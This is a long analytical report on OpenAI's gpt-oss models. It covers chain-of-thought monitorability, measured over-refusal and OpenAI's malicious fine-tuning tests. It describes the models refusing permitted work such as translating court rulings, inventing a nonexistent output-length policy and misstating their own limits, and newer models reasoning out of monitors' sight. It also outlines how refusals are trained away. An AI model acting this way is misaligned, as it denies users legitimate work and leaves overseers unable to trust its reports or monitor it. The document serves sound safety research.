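The user then asks what "chive" becomes when "f" replaces "ch". The model concludes in its CoT that the answer is "five" and drafts a reply containing the word. It then notices the problem and instead gives the user a muddled description of a number just under six. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b reliably follows system instructions in its output but often disobeys them in its CoT. A developer who displayed the CoT would therefore defeat the instruction.

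Not training the CoT to look safe creates a difficulty that closed models largely avoid. If a closed model writes dangerous information in its CoT and then refuses to answer, the user normally sees only the refusal. Someone who runs gpt-oss privately can read both. OpenAI did not publish a separate safety score for the raw CoT, so it is hard to say how often this matters. But a person who wants harmful answers from gpt-oss can also edit its reasoning or fine-tune away its refusals. Training the CoT to look safe would hinder that person only modestly, and would make the CoT less useful to anyone monitoring the model.

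Rivals can train their own models on the CoT, which shows a method for solving a difficult problem as well as the result. Nvidia has already trained one of its models on responses from gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI thus gave up some of the advantage it had protected in its closed models, but the additional loss was probably limited because, by August 2025, competitors could already learn from the visible reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

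### How much does the CoT reveal?

A CoT is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. It can be monitored even if it leaves out much of that process, as long as it contains enough information for a reader to detect or predict the behaviour in question.

In refusal experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b almost always made the same choice from the same chain of thought. This is encouraging for monitoring, because someone who reads the finished chain should usually be able to predict whether the model will refuse. It does not establish that the reasons in the chain were the model's real reasons.

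Ri and colleagues' results cast doubt on that point. If gpt-oss-20b's internal state usually predicts a refusal before the model has written any reasons, some of the text may only justify a decision the model was already likely to make. The same result also suggests that developers can use open weights to monitor the model's internal state as well as its words.

Both studies concern refusals, where the model has little reason to hide anything. To deceive a monitor, a model would need to reason without writing down the incriminating part, or to control what it writes while still completing the task. Researchers call the second ability CoT controllability and test it by instructing models on how to write their reasoning.

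In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that this ability was low across leading reasoning models. Larger models had more control, and control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. The counting example is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because gpt-oss-120b could reasonably have taken the instruction about what not to say to apply only to its answer. OpenAI also doesn't report how often such lapses occur.

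Poor control is reassuring because a model that cannot keep a word out of its CoT when asked is less likely to keep a plan out of it. But a model might fail at an arbitrary writing exercise and still have learned, through a penalty like Google's, to omit one particular subject. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over their CoT than OpenAI's, with Gemini 3.1 Pro having the most of all, but this does not show that training on the CoT caused the difference.

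OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) complicates the March finding about post-training. It reports that RL and model-generated training data can increase controllability, so the effect of post-training may depend on the type of RL and data. This is relevant to gpt-oss, which went through what OpenAI calls a "high-compute RL stage". Avoiding direct pressure on the CoT removes one known cause of concealment, but other parts of post-training can still affect how well monitoring works.

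The November study also measured how well models solve problems without a CoT. Base models that predict text more accurately did better, as did models with certain architectural changes. A model that can do more of a task without a CoT has less need to write its reasoning down. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that CoT monitoring will get harder as models become more capable.

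### Measuring monitorability in newer models

OpenAI measures monitorability with a score called g-mean². *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 post, defines it as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that detects 90% of the misbehaviour and correctly clears 95% of the harmless cases scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor. They found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, which suggests that gpt-oss's low-effort setting may save money but make the model harder to monitor.

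The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a small developer who uses a weaker monitor than GPT-5 may miss evidence in the CoT. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for calculating g-mean². Developers can use them to compare monitors on gpt-oss before relying on one.

OpenAI's newer closed models are harder to monitor by this kind of test. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports lower CoT monitorability than in earlier models. Astra's reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. The essay predicts that CoT monitoring will probably never be easier than it is now. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also think Astra does less of its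 reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of models before release.

These results do not apply directly to gpt-oss, which is older and less capable than Astra. OpenAI's later training choices cannot make the already published copies of gpt-oss harder to monitor, but people who fine-tune their own copies can. A developer who penalises embarrassing text in the CoT, perhaps just to make it presentable to customers, would apply the same pressure that OpenAI chose to avoid.

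## Do the models refuse too much?

The day after the release, VentureBeat described reactions to gpt-oss as split almost evenly between enthusiasm and disappointment. Some people were already complaining that the models refused too much. OpenAI had not reported on over-refusal for gpt-oss, so for some time people had only anecdotes to argue from.

### The complaints of August 2025

The simplest complaints were about refusals of harmless requests. In a forum for programmers, one user reported asking gpt-oss to translate a chapter of a science fiction novel. The model refused on the ground that the text put minors in a sexual context. The user split the book into smaller and smaller pieces and traced the refusal to two innocent sentences about a romance between 17-year-old side characters. In smile1030's Hugging Face thread *This model’s censorship is insane*, which is mostly about Chinese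 models, one participant called gpt-oss "utterly paranoid" for refusing even jokes about politics.

Other users objected that much of the reasoning went into deciding whether to answer. The user with the novel said that gpt-oss mostly checked requests against policy. This checking takes time on a home computer, and hosting companies charge for the tokens it uses. People noticed partly because, unlike users of OpenAI's closed models, they could read the full chain of thought (CoT).

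Sometimes the model seemed to apply a rule too broadly. One user typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get gpt-oss to name the song. It suggested many other songs instead, and would not run a web search containing the lyrics. There is probably a rule against reproducing copyrighted lyrics, but naming a song does not reproduce them.

In other cases the rule itself appears to be made up. Theodophilus documented one such case in *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, after running gpt-oss-120b on a private server at high reasoning effort and asking for a 40,000-token fantasy story. The system message gave the permitted length as 131,072 tokens, the maximum output OpenAI lists. The model's CoT nonetheless included a policy on "Excessively Long Output", with wording that called for politely declining requests for more than about 5,000 characters. It also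 equated 40,000 tokens with about 300,000 words, roughly ten times too many. The answer didn't mention any policy. It falsely stated that the model's output window was too small and offered to write the story over several messages.

Rewording the prompt sometimes got the model to try, and it then wrote about 15,000 tokens that Theodophilus considered decent prose. Another commenter reported the same trouble. A third called the refusal "a feature, not a bug", arguing that nobody would read hundreds of generated pages.

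Complaints about creative writing went beyond refusals. VentureBeat reported that the model inserted equations into poems, and quoted a commentator who thought it good at maths and coding but lacking in "taste and common sense". People who wanted roleplay, especially erotic roleplay, complained of refusals. Refusals and poor writing are separate problems. A model that complies with a request for a horror story can still write a dull one, so removing its refusals would not improve its writing.

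### What satisfied users reported

Speed impressed even some critics. Some hosts ran gpt-oss-120b at up to 3,000 tokens per second, and one user found it incredible that the model ran well on a laptop, even though it had just given them buggy code. Another programmer got clearly better results from gpt-oss-120b than from Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1 or Qwen 3 on a personal set of prompts, but cautioned that such first impressions do not always last.

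VentureBeat also quoted Simon Willison, who called the release "really impressive" and praised its results in reasoning and science. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School thought the United States now probably had the best open-weight models, or close to it, but expected the lead to disappear quickly.

Privacy is another reason to want a model of this kind. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, for example, gives its staff language models that run on the court's own computers, to draft translations and summaries in the country's official languages. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how models refuse to process rulings in criminal cases there because the rulings contain detailed accounts of violence and sexual offences. Organisations with the most sensitive documents have the strongest reason to run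 a model like gpt-oss privately, but they are also the most likely to trigger its refusals.

Many businesses never handle that kind of material. One participant in the programmers' forum pointed out that "it doesn't follow instructions" can mean that a model won't play an erotic character or that it adds fields to a data format the developer specified, and that only the second matters for some work. Recruitly, a recruiting-software company, reports in *OpenAI* (2026), its page of results for gpt-oss-120b, that the model passed all 18 of the company's test jobs, with a median time of 0.9 seconds and a cost of $0.0002 per task. The jobs included turning a web profile into structured data and rewriting a support reply. The test was small and in-house, and neither of those two jobs gives a model any reason to refuse, but the same is true of much office work.

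Few early users praised the models' caution. A company with a customer-facing chatbot may well be glad that it errs on the side of refusing, but people rarely post about a refusal that prevented an embarrassment.

### What the anecdotes can establish

A detailed report like Theodophilus's shows that a behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs. People who got what they wanted had little reason to open a discussion, and those who post about a new model in its first week are not typical users.

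Many of them were also running the models badly, or through hosts that did poorly in the comparison Willison reported at the time. Researchers also got suspect results. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reported a score of 66 for gpt-oss-120b on the MMLU knowledge test, far below the 85.9 that OpenAI had measured even at low reasoning effort. It also scored the smaller model higher, at 69. The cause is unclear, but the model alone probably doesn't explain a result that far from OpenAI's.

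Faulty software explains poor answers better than it explains refusals. A wrongly rendered prompt might make a model ramble or lose track of a task, but it is less likely to make the model write several coherent paragraphs about a content policy. The reports of refusals therefore deserve somewhat more weight than the early judgments of the models' intelligence.

Complaints about refusals and complaints about missing knowledge often came from the same people. gpt-oss knows little about popular culture, and someone who had found it ignorant about films and games would be less forgiving when it also declined a request. Some users blamed both faults on OpenAI, which they thought was so concerned with safety that it had stripped out everything else. Tests that count only refusals can separate them from gaps in knowledge.

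### How often do the models refuse harmless requests?

Whether models refuse too much depends heavily on the prompts used to test them. The XSTest benchmark has 250 harmless questions written to sound dangerous, and current models answer nearly all of them. FalseReject is a harder set of the same kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several closed models on both, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest questions and between 15.2% and 45.2% of the FalseReject questions.

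Researchers have mostly tested gpt-oss on other prompts, so an exact comparison with those closed models is impossible. But the prompts cover a wide range, and the refusal rate rises steeply as the subject becomes more sensitive.

For everyday requests, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. gpt-oss-120b refused 4.3% of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7%, and Beam, the open model that the report introduces, 2.3%. Beam had an advantage because its developers used WildChat prompts in its training. The rate of over-refusal is probably lower than these figures, since some users presumably asked for things that a model ought to refuse. The test of assistants by Lei and colleagues also suggests a low rate in ordinary use, since gpt-oss-120b accepted almost every question that suited its job.

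Offensive language raises the refusal rate. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had several models improve social media posts written by people, some of them hateful. gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89% of the time, compared with 0.45% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second dataset, where the task was to draft a post, the rates were similar, at 1.11% and 0.86%. The researchers told the grader, a Llama model, to count empty or garbled output as a refusal. gpt-oss is prone to formatting failures, so a few of these may have been counted as refusals.

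The Swiss court material is harder. Wuhrmann and colleagues took 100 passages from public criminal rulings, 89 of them in a category covering sexual offences and the abuse of minors. They chose passages for how severe the content was, without checking whether any model refused them, so that the selection would not favour one model over another. They turned the passages into 5,200 requests for a translation or summary in German, French, Italian or English, and ran each request three times. Three grading models voted on every response and agreed almost perfectly on which were refusals. The results below are percentages.

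| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Translations with an added warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These are clear cases of over-refusal, since the rulings are public, the task adds nothing to them, and Qwen3 completed all of it. gpt-oss-20b was the strictest of the five, but it completed at least 85% of the work, and its responses never included a lecture to the clerk about the content.

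Writing the instruction in the language of the passage, rather than the language of the desired translation, also multiplied gpt-oss-20b's odds of refusing by about 2.6. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in outcomes to randomness between repeated attempts at the same request. A screenshot of one refusal may therefore show a request that the model would have answered on a second try.

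The highest refusal rates come from military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of them. US Army veterans wrote the first, which has 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. gpt-oss-120b generated the 1,047 questions in the second, and three other models wrote the third by varying the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the armed forces and so has an interest in showing that general models are unsuitable. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused for reasons of safety or policy.

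| Model | Veterans' questions | Questions by gpt-oss-120b | Variations on the veterans' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.7 | 42.8 | 25.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 45.1 | 76.8 | 29.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.6 | 58.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.2 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.7 | 98.9 | 84.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.0 | 95.3 | 78.5 |

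The 97% refusal rate is so high partly because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. The questions are also legitimate only if a soldier is asking, which a model usually cannot check, so a developer could reasonably want a public chatbot to decline some of them. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate itself. gpt-oss refuses far more often than DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, but at nearly the same rate as GPT-5.2, so whatever makes it strict in this field is also present in OpenAI's closed models.

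The second column contains an odd result. FitzGerald and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to write legitimate questions that a model might classify as unsafe, and to filter out any requests for help with illegal activities. It then refused 98.9% of the remaining questions. Evidently, it could classify a question as legitimate when filtering and still refuse to answer it.

The grading method may exaggerate the gap somewhat. A program first searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and a grading model examined only the responses that contained one. A response that dodged the question without using such a phrase would have been counted as an answer. Other models may benefit from this more than gpt-oss, which hardly ever dodges. On the veterans' questions, gpt-oss-20b never gave a vague or partial answer in place of a refusal, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 12.8% of the time.

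This all-or-nothing behavior is consistent with OpenAI's older safety training, which lacked the safe completions that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. On the questions gpt-oss-120b wrote, GPT-5.2 deflected 7.1% of the time and gpt-oss-120b never did. In the court results, gpt-oss-20b likewise refused at times but never gave a warning.

Ri and colleagues measured an over-refusal rate of 44.9% for gpt-oss-20b, which is between the rates for the court rulings and the military questions. It is also near the top of the range for closed models on FalseReject, although the prompts were different.

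The Beam report may help explain such rates. During reinforcement learning (RL) on safety, Beam's teacher model got better at refusing harmful requests, by 8.3% in relative terms, but complied with 10.5% fewer harmless ones. Distilling that teacher into the final model reversed most of the change. In an earlier experiment, the team enlarged the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or method. Over-refusal fell by almost half, though the larger teacher handled harmful requests slightly less well. If OpenAI's training worked similarly, a small model with strong safety training would probably refuse too much. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the two gpt-oss models behave almost identically on military questions.

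### Contested political speech

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to help write contentious political speech and records how often they comply. VentureBeat reported that gpt-oss-120b complied just under 40% of the time, near the bottom of comparable open models. In a later account of its grading, SpeechMap gave an average of about 64% across the 269 models in its records. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus scores 80% and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning 87%. Some models comply less often than gpt-oss-120b, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 29% without reasoning and 36% with it.

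Refusals are hard to grade because a response may refuse and then do what the user asked, or agree and then write something evasive. SpeechMap found that two grading models typically agree on slightly less than 80% of individual responses. But the errors largely cancel out over a full test. When SpeechMap replaced its grader, the average model's score moved by about one percentage point. Grading errors are therefore too small to explain the gap of more than 20 points between gpt-oss-120b and the average.

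The choice of questions matters more. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation, ranked models on their openness to disputed social and political topics and placed OpenAI's GPT-5 second. It found Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 the most restrictive, with frequent refusals on politically sensitive subjects. SpeechMap ranked OpenAI 16th out of 19 developers. The two results are compatible because GPT-5 and gpt-oss are different models, but they make it hard to say that OpenAI's models are in general more or less politically restrictive than Chinese ones.

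VentureBeat also relayed a narrower complaint, that gpt-oss resists criticising China or Russia but is readier to criticise the United States and the European Union. A study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews content decisions at Meta, makes this plausible. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* explains that the board asked ten widely used models for material critical of governments and leaders. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* gives the average refusal rates as 14% for permissive countries and 34% for restrictive ones. The restrictive countries included China but not Russia. The models came from six companies, including OpenAI, so if gpt-oss does criticise China less readily, much of the industry's models probably do too.

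### Do effort and the system message change refusals?

A user who meets an unreasonable refusal can try two things without retraining the model: a different effort setting and a different system message.

Longer reasoning could reduce refusals by helping a model identify harmless questions, or increase them by giving it more chances to find a reason to decline. Studies of other models have found both effects. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight models on requests that would shift power from one party to another, without reasoning and at two levels of reasoning effort. The odds of refusal were 0.31 times the no-reasoning odds at the first level and 0.21 times at the second. A request refused half the time without reasoning would therefore be refused about 24% of the time at the first level and 17% at the second.

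*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that turning reasoning on changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 percentage points in two Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In the military tests, however, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the veterans' questions without reasoning and 83.3% with it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok 4.20 in SpeechMap, where the model complied with 98.2% of requests with reasoning and 62.6% without it.

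Reasoning can therefore raise or lower refusals, even in two models from the same company. SpeechMap suggests that RL for reasoning can distort other behaviour if the developer doesn't watch for it, and that a developer may have tuned refusals in only one of the two modes. If so, refusals would depend more on how the model was trained than on whether it reasons before answering.

gpt-oss learned to look for a relevant policy while reasoning, so one might expect more reasoning to bring more refusals. Ri and colleagues found this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning, and the difference between low and high effort could be much smaller. None of these studies ran gpt-oss at all three settings on harmless requests. It would be a cheap experiment, and anyone annoyed by refusals could reasonably start by trying low effort.

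System messages can have a large effect on how often other models refuse. After SpeechMap recorded a low score for Grok 4 Fast, xAI rewrote the model's system prompt, and compliance rose from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning and from 77.9% to 97.9% without. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that changing only the system prompt could substantially raise or lower refusals on three over-refusal benchmarks, including XSTest and OR-Bench.

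Wuhrmann and colleagues tried several system prompts on Llama 3.3 70B. A single sentence identifying the user's institution as a court halved its refusals. A longer prompt that added explicit permission to process sensitive content reduced them only moderately, perhaps because the permission draws attention to the danger, while a plain statement of context makes the request look normal. The team did not repeat this on gpt-oss-20b, which they tested only without a system prompt. A real court would supply one, so the model's 14.7% refusal rate for summaries may be higher than court staff would see.

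The evidence for gpt-oss comes mostly from Theodophilus, who found that the model applied a nonexistent length limit even when a system message stated the permitted length. The instruction hierarchy does not help in such a case, because the model apparently ranked its policy above even the system message.

### How could a model invent a policy?

Deliberative alignment suggests an explanation, though it remains a hypothesis. A model trained on reasoning about policies missing from the prompt learns the content of certain rules, but it also learns to cite a rule whenever a request looks unusual. It can do this even when none of the rules it learned apply. Once it has written "the policy says", it has to continue with some rule, so it makes up one that sounds right, the same way language models make up dates and book titles.

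RL would not necessarily correct the mistake. If the graders ignored the content of the CoT, as OpenAI says, a false quotation there would not reduce the model's reward as long as the final answer scored well.

The CoT Theodophilus published fits this account fairly well. The supposed rule changes over the course of the CoT. It first covers content that would "exceed typical usage", then anything over 5,000 characters "or similar", and then texts of around 100 pages. One of these versions is followed by a note that the wording is "not exactly but something like that". The model would probably reproduce a rule more consistently if it had seen it thousands of times in training. A commenter who tried both sizes of gpt-oss also reported implausible policies, and confused reasoning about policies that may be real.

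The military tests provide some indirect support. Many of the questions that gpt-oss-120b wrote can't be answered, because they contain made-up terms or ask about "the carrier" without specifying which one. Llama 4 Scout cited a lack of information in 12.1% of cases. gpt-oss-120b never did, and cited safety or policy almost every time. It seems to cite policy even when the honest reason would be a lack of information, which also fits how rarely it answers "I don't know" on factual tests.

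There are at least two other explanations. Theodophilus believes that the limit is real and left over from rules that OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT, where long answers tie up shared computers. The CoT mentions ChatGPT and a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and Theodophilus got similar arguments on several attempts. Outsiders can't rule this explanation out, because OpenAI has not published the internal policies it used in training. The shifting wording is evidence against it, but a model might reproduce a real rule inaccurately.

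The policy may also have little to do with the refusal. If OpenAI trained the model mainly on answers of ordinary length, the model may have a strong tendency to avoid writing a short book in one go, and the policy it cites may be a justification for a refusal it would have made anyway. Ri and colleagues found that refusals in gpt-oss-20b could be predicted early. Their finding concerned safety refusals, but it makes this kind of after-the-fact justification more plausible.

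Running the same request a hundred times could help distinguish these explanations. The wording should converge if the model remembers a real rule, whereas the details should vary if it makes the rule up on the spot. In the second case, it should also invent similar rules for other odd but harmless requests that no company would write a policy about. A researcher could also test gpt-oss-safeguard, a related model that OpenAI trained to apply a policy given in its prompt. The researcher could give it a short policy that sets no length limit and check whether it cites one anyway. Any false quotation would be easy to catch because the full policy would be in the prompt.

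### How far the complaints hold up

The measurements support users' complaints that gpt-oss refuses legitimate work on sensitive subjects. It refused such work more often than the Qwen models in the court and military tests, and far more often than DeepSeek R1 in the military tests. For ordinary purposes, it seems to refuse a few requests in a hundred at most, so the measurements don't support the impression that it is unusable there.

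Even a low refusal rate can be irritating. At 4.3%, someone who sends 20 unrelated requests has about a 58% chance of at least one refusal, compared with 37% at Beam's rate of 2.3%. In practice refusals cluster by subject, so users can give different but accurate accounts of the same model. A programmer may go months without seeing a refusal, while a crime novelist or a translator of court rulings may see them every day.

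There is weaker evidence that OpenAI made its open models much stricter than its closed ones. The military results are nearly identical for gpt-oss and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Luna refused far less often than gpt-oss to edit hateful posts, but it is a newer model, and OpenAI changed its approach to safety training after gpt-oss. A fairer comparison would be with o4-mini, but OpenAI did not publish gpt-oss results on the over-refusal test it reported for o4-mini.

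Invented policies are harder to judge because the evidence consists of individual reports, which nobody seems to have counted. The same is true of refusals in fiction and roleplay. The safety policy does not cause the equations in the models' poetry.

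## How did OpenAI test what a malicious user could make of the model?

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI built harmful versions of it. It trained the model to stop refusing, then to be as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity, a procedure it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT). It compared these versions with its closed model o3 and with open-weight models that attackers could already download.

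### Why refusal tests were not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, whose study describes MFT, see a basic flaw in this approach because it tests the model as released, and an attacker can change it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to do so, and highly motivated attackers are the greater concern.

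One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After MFT, it scored above OpenAI's human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help with creating a known threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

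OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning (MFT) only to biology and cybersecurity. It considered gpt-oss far from High capability in self-improvement, and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer because the model had already trained on many software and research tasks.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI imagined the attacker as a team skilled in machine learning, with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), the ability to collect specialised training data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The team could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of extra post-training.

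The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would also cost seven figures, about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. OpenAI assumes that the attacker lacks both the expertise and the computing power to train a model from scratch, but at the upper end of this budget, expertise and data would probably be greater obstacles than computing power.

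To imitate such a team, OpenAI used the same RL system it uses to train its own reasoning models. It started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and ran it at high reasoning effort throughout. It did not repeat the process with gpt-oss-20b, the less capable model. OpenAI did not release the modified models, and it described the method only in outline to avoid instructing attackers.

The scenario leaves out organisations with more resources, which could go further, even without intending harm. The safety organisation METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

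### Removing refusals and adding skills

MFT has two parts. The first produces a helpful-only model, which is meant to comply with every request. OpenAI continued RL with a reward for answering unsafe prompts, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA after OpenAI slightly tuned the training settings.

The second part was to make the model more skilled in a dangerous field. For biology, OpenAI trained the model further on using a web browser and on specialist biology tasks. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 practice challenges in a closed computing environment and blocked websites that contained the solutions, so the model had to solve the challenges itself.

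Removing refusals and adding browsing produced much of the gain in biology. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model already answered every test question. Even after training with a browser, the cybersecurity version did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

### Biology: close to o3

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so it used a helpful-only version of o3 as its main baseline. This version doesn't refuse requests, so it approximates what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards, for instance by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

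OpenAI's four main internal tests each have a human baseline.

| Test | Human baseline | gpt-oss-120b after MFT, against the baseline | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | One point above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab procedures) | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both | Below |
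| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

The comparison with o3 comes from Wallace and colleagues, who tested the near-final version. OpenAI repeated the tests on the release version for the model card, and in those tests o3 came first on tacit knowledge as well as on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. The one-point lead on tacit knowledge is therefore too small to mean much.

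OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. The procedures were not available online, so a model cannot pass by remembering a published answer. Diagnosing failed experiments was still a clear weakness, as no model in the comparison reached the expert baseline on this test or on ProtocolQA.

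SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, supplied four further tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio also assessed the model more broadly, including through manual testing by experts, and rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

### Cybersecurity: little improvement

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants exploit a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the cybersecurity version came within 3 percentage points of o3. MFT seems to have raised its score slightly, but the difference from the original model was within the margin of error.

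OpenAI ran harder tests in a cyber range, an imitation computer network where the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. OpenAI had no measured human baseline, but expected that a professional could complete all five scenarios. No model completed any of them unaided. OpenAI's two documents disagree about the results with hints. According to the model card, the models still solved none of the scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues suggest they had some success.

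The model typically failed because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with tools, or abandoned promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work through long tasks, which may be why more practice on security problems made little difference.

An attacker can also keep trying. OpenAI fitted a curve to the percentage of professional challenges that the model solved at least once in k attempts:

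pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only ten independent ones. OpenAI estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the challenges. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many when searching open-source code in private, but so many failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

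### How OpenAI estimated marginal risk

OpenAI also wanted to know the release's marginal risk, or how much harm it would add. It expected gpt-oss to be most likely to add harm in biology, so it ran its biology tests on three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. When these models refused, OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get an answer.

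The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, though seldom by much. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat R1 on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three competing models on the long-form questions. On TroubleshootingBench, both the fine-tuned and the original gpt-oss beat those three by a statistically significant margin.

On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing, though part of this gap could be chance. The text-only virology test had only 101 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Averaging over four tests narrows that margin, but a lead of a few points is still uncertain.

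OpenAI had planned to compare gpt-oss mainly with R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study. It was too late to include them in SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI added them to its internal tests. It concluded that these models were already capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier. The estimate of marginal risk fell partly because other companies had released stronger models.

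OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after MFT. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release the model. However, they write in their abstract that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities", and in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper they describe the net new harm from the release as "limited".

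### What the outside reviewers could judge

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

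In response to some of these recommendations, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test and tried more elaborate ways of running the cybersecurity model. It explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations.

- One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some experiments and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
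- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the High assessment because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test provided the same information.
- The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse its harmless test questions, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

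METR's published account shows that its review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or bring out more of the model's abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. The first results OpenAI shared came from applying MFT to o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

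METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. It considers five of those six implemented and one partly addressed. Its table lists eight of the 17 as implemented, whereas OpenAI counted nine.

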